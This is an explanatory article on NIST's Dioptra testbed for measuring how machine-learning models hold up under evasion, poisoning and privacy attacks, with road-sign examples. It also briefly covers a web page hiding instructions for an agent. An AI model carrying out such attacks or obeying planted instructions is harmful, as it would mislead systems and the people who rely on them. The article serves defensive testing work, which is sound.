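Dioptra runs a model under normal conditions and under attack, and records how the results differ. *Motivation*, a page of NIST's documentation for the software, describes a contest in which researchers keep inventing defences and others keep inventing attacks that defeat them. Most evaluations cover only a narrow range of conditions, and a defence that stops one attack on one model may fail against another attack or on another model. NIST built Dioptra so that researchers could test many combinations of attacks, defences and models in the same way and keep track of the results.

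### Three kinds of attack

The documentation covers attacks on predictive AI, which classifies or predicts things rather than generating content. NIST sorts these attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. All three can target a system that reads road signs from photos.

An evasion attack changes the input. The attacker might alter a photo of a stop sign with noise too faint for a person to notice, so that the system reads it as a speed limit sign. Or the attacker might print a colourful patch and stick it on the real sign. People can see the patch, but the attacker doesn't have to alter the image file.

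A poisoning attack changes the training data. Suppose an attacker adds photos of stop signs with small yellow stickers, all labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model could then work normally until someone puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem if none of the test photos had stickers.

A privacy attack, which NIST also calls an "oracle" attack, extracts information from the model. The attacker sends it images and studies the answers, either to build a copy of the model or to work out whether a particular image was in the training set. Identifying training images matters more for medical scans than for road signs, because it could reveal that someone was a patient at a certain hospital. These attacks don't lower the model's accuracy, so the tester has to measure something else, such as how often the attacker guesses correctly.

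### How the combinations multiply

Defences are just as varied. Some change how a developer trains the model, while others clean up each input before the model processes it. Testing every combination of 4 attacks, 5 defences, 3 models and 2 datasets takes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 tests. A sixth defence would add 24 more. Trying each attack at three strengths would triple the total. At two hours per test, the original 120 would take one machine ten days.

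NIST calls this a "combinatorial explosion". Dioptra reduces the work of setting up the combinations, though not their number. Ideally, the team writes 14 reusable pieces (4 + 5 + 3 + 2) and combines them as needed, instead of writing 120 separate programs.

The team still has to decide which tests are worth running. NIST showed the first version to a federal advisory board in July 2022 and recommended starting with assumptions about the threat and where the model would operate, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022). It advised researchers to then pick the attacks relevant to their product and measurements that fit the most serious risks. NIST also suggested asking whether the product needed AI at all.

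### How a test runs

Dioptra is mainly a system for running the user's own code in an organised way, and it runs only Python. In NIST's *Workflow Architecture* and NIST's *Dioptra Components*, the agency describes the parts, which fit together as follows:

1. The user writes each step of the test as a Python function and stores the functions in a plugin. One function might load images, another might attack them, and another might measure accuracy.
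2. An entrypoint joins these functions into a workflow. It specifies which function's output goes into which other function. It also has parameters, the settings that a user can change for each run, such as the dataset or the strength of the attack.
3. An experiment groups related entrypoints and their runs.
4. The user starts a job, which is one run of an entrypoint with particular settings.
5. The job waits in a queue until a worker picks it up. A worker is a self-contained software environment with everything the job needs.
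6. The worker runs the functions in order. It records metrics, such as accuracy, and saves the outputs that the user chose to keep, such as a trained model or a set of attacked images. Dioptra's name for these saved outputs is "artifacts".

In Dioptra's vocabulary, the 120 tests above would be 120 jobs, and they could all belong to one experiment.

A job can use the artifacts from an earlier one, so a team can train a model once, save it, and load it for every attack. This saves a lot of computing time.

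Users control all this through a web page or from their own Python programs. The software can run on a laptop, but NIST's *Architecture Overview* warns of "strong computational constraints" there. Users can instead spread it over several machines and give the heavy work to those with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. SC Media reported that NIST's official test machine in 2024 was an NVIDIA DGX server with four GPUs. The Commerce Department had suggested that Dioptra could help small businesses, but many of them don't own a comparable server.

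### What makes a test repeatable

Dioptra saves a snapshot of a plugin, entrypoint or other component every time a user changes it, so someone repeating an old test can see which version of the code it used. Dioptra also warns users when an entrypoint relies on an old version of a plugin, as NIST's *Using Saved Artifacts* shows. NIST's examples of what gets a snapshot don't include datasets loaded from outside Dioptra, so a careful team would also keep a fixed copy of its data.

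Dioptra also checks that the declared types of inputs and outputs match. A type might be a whole number, a table of data or a trained model. NIST's *Entrypoints* gives the example of a workflow that passes text to a function expecting a table. Dioptra flags the mismatch before the job starts, so the user doesn't find out hours into a run. Declared types also make it easier to combine plugins by different people, but the check can't detect whether the user has picked the wrong table.

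A repeatable test can still be wrong. For example, in NIST's tutorial *Building a Multi-Step Workflow*, a job draws 1,000 random numbers centred on −5, adds random noise to them, and squares the results. Both random steps use the same seed, a starting value that makes a program produce the same "random" numbers every time. With the example's settings, the noise is therefore an exact copy of the original numbers' deviations from −5, so adding it doubles each number's distance from −5 instead of blurring the data.

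The published output confirms this. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, doubles from 3.0888 to 6.1775, and the lowest value falls from −17.33 to −29.66. Independent noise would have raised the standard deviation to only about 4.4. NIST notes that the variance increases but doesn't explain why.

The slip is harmless in a tutorial about connecting steps, but in a real robustness test it could mean that the "random" noise wasn't random with respect to the data. Dioptra's checks wouldn't catch it, because all the types are correct, and anyone who repeated the job would get the same flawed result. But the saved code and settings make such a mistake easier for an outsider to find.

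### One robustness test from start to finish

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when conditions change or someone attacks it. NIST outlines a robustness test for image models in its workflow guide but gives no results, so **the numbers below are invented**.

A team wants to test its road sign reader against evasion attacks. The team's first entrypoint prepares the training images, trains the model and saves it. The second loads 1,000 test images, computes small changes likely to confuse the model, and saves the altered copies. A third runs the saved model on the original and altered images and records its accuracy on each set. The team then trains a second model with a defence and repeats the test.

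| Invented results | Clean images correct | Attacked images correct | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 950 (95%) | 620 (62%) | 33 points |
| With the defence | 930 (93%) | 810 (81%) | 12 points |

The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by two points and raises it on attacked images by 19 points. It is therefore worth using only if attacks are common enough, and the table doesn't show how often they happen.

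The team should also run the attack again on the defended model, even though Dioptra makes it easy to reuse the attacked images saved from the first test. Those images were made to confuse the first model. An attacker who knew about the defence would make new images to get around it, and the defended model might then score much lower than 81%.

Dioptra organises and records all of this, but it has no pass mark and doesn't certify models. It doesn't determine whether 81% is good enough for a car, or whether the team chose a serious attack. A company could truthfully advertise that it had tested its model with Dioptra after trying only one weak attack. A buyer should ask for the plugins, settings and results, and ideally rerun the test.

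NIST intends Dioptra for developers testing their own models, customers deciding what to buy, and auditors. In 2022, it also suggested that consumers might eventually use the software to verify how a company had assessed a product. An auditor could use Dioptra to collect evidence but would need a standard for passing from another source.

### Versions

Dioptra left its pre-release stage in July 2024 with version 1.0.0. The main additions were the web interface, user logins, and a record of where every element of an experiment came from, according to a NIST spokesperson quoted by SC Media. This record is central to repeating a test, so the pre-release version was much less useful for that.

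Version 1.1.0 followed almost 19 months later, on February 19, 2026, according to the release list on PyPI (2026), the main public index of Python software. NIST had added the older versions to the index only a month earlier. Version 1.1.0 was still the latest on PyPI in May 2026, and NIST's online manual, *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation*, still covered that version in June.

Dioptra still lacks access controls, which determine who can see or change what. In July 2024, NIST wrote in its data catalogue that Dioptra had user logins, "with access controls coming soon", and it used the same words in the project description for version 1.1.0. For now, Dioptra has a single user group, called "public". This doesn't matter much to one team working alone, but a laboratory testing models from two rival companies would probably want to install a separate copy for each, even though NIST promotes Dioptra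 as a tool that several groups can share.

In the project description for version 1.1.0, NIST replaced the "risks" that Dioptra helps users track with "potential benefits and negative consequences". It gave no reason there. The change fits the government's wider move away from the language of AI safety, but it may not reflect any change in what the software does. NIST's *Dioptra Overview* still referred to tracking "AI risks" in August 2026.

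### Language models, agents and online services

NIST originally built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers. SC Media reported that users could adapt it to other systems, such as speech recognition. The examples in NIST's workflow guide are vision and audio models, and the guide doesn't mention language models or agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

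Because a plugin can contain almost any Python code, a user could still write one that sends prompts to a language model and scores the answers. Dioptra would handle the queue, settings and records as usual, but the user would have to find or write the attacks and the scoring method, which are the hard parts of testing a language model.

NIST's research on attacks has moved faster than its software. The 2022 version of Dioptra followed a 2019 NIST taxonomy with the same three categories. The current documentation cites a newer edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, but uses only its categories for predictive AI. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, explains that this edition also covers generative AI and attacks that aim at misuse. In a November 9 bulletin, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the next edition, which focuses on agents.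 An attacker might, for instance, hide instructions on a web page that an agent will read. To test that in Dioptra, a user would have to build the web page, the agent's tools and a way to tell whether the agent had followed the instructions.

Models available only through an online interface are also harder to test. Press coverage in 2024 reported that Dioptra could test only models that users could run locally. A custom plugin could probably get around this, since Python code routinely sends requests to online services. But the user could then run fewer kinds of attack. Many evasion attacks use the model's internal calculations to find the most damaging change to an input, and an online service usually hides those calculations. Testing a poisoning attack requires control over some of the training data.

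Tests would also be harder to repeat. Dioptra can save a snapshot of the user's code and settings, but not of a model on another company's servers. If the company updated the model between two jobs, the results might change and the user couldn't see why.

### Who uses it?

There is very little public evidence that anyone outside the project uses Dioptra. No company, agency or research group seems to have published an account of testing a model with it. NIST told SC Media in 2024 that user feedback had helped shape the software, so Dioptra presumably had some users, but NIST didn't name them.

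The OECD invites users of the AI tools in its catalogue to describe their experience, but the entry for Dioptra has no use cases. The entry isn't evidence of use or quality, since the OECD doesn't vet or endorse the tools it lists.

The figures on GitHub, where NIST publishes the source code, suggest moderate interest. NIST's official page there showed the following in August 2025:

| NIST project | Stars | Forks |
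|---|---|---|
| macOS security settings | 2,100 | 250 |
| OSCAL, a format for describing security controls | 763 | 211 |
| FiPy, a solver for equations in physics | 564 | 170 |
| Face recognition vendor test | 281 | 117 |
| Dioptra | 260 | 46 |

A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is someone's copy of a project, often made to change it. Neither shows that anyone ran a test. Dioptra had about an eighth as many stars as the macOS project, although NIST featured both among the six projects at the top of a page with 1,326 repositories. The comparison is rough, because some of the other featured projects are much older or serve a far larger audience.

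Private use could be higher than published use, because anyone can download and run Dioptra without telling NIST, and a company that finds a weakness in its own model has good reason to keep quiet. Academic users have less reason for secrecy, so the apparent lack of papers is stronger evidence that few of them use it.

The effort of getting started may partly explain this. SC Media reported that the documentation and demonstrations could help people with little programming experience, but a real test requires Python functions, a workflow file and a running set of software containers. Parts of the manual are also unfinished. In June 2026, NIST's *Plugins*, the reference page for the component that holds all the user's code, still had placeholders instead of two explanations of how to pass inputs to a function.
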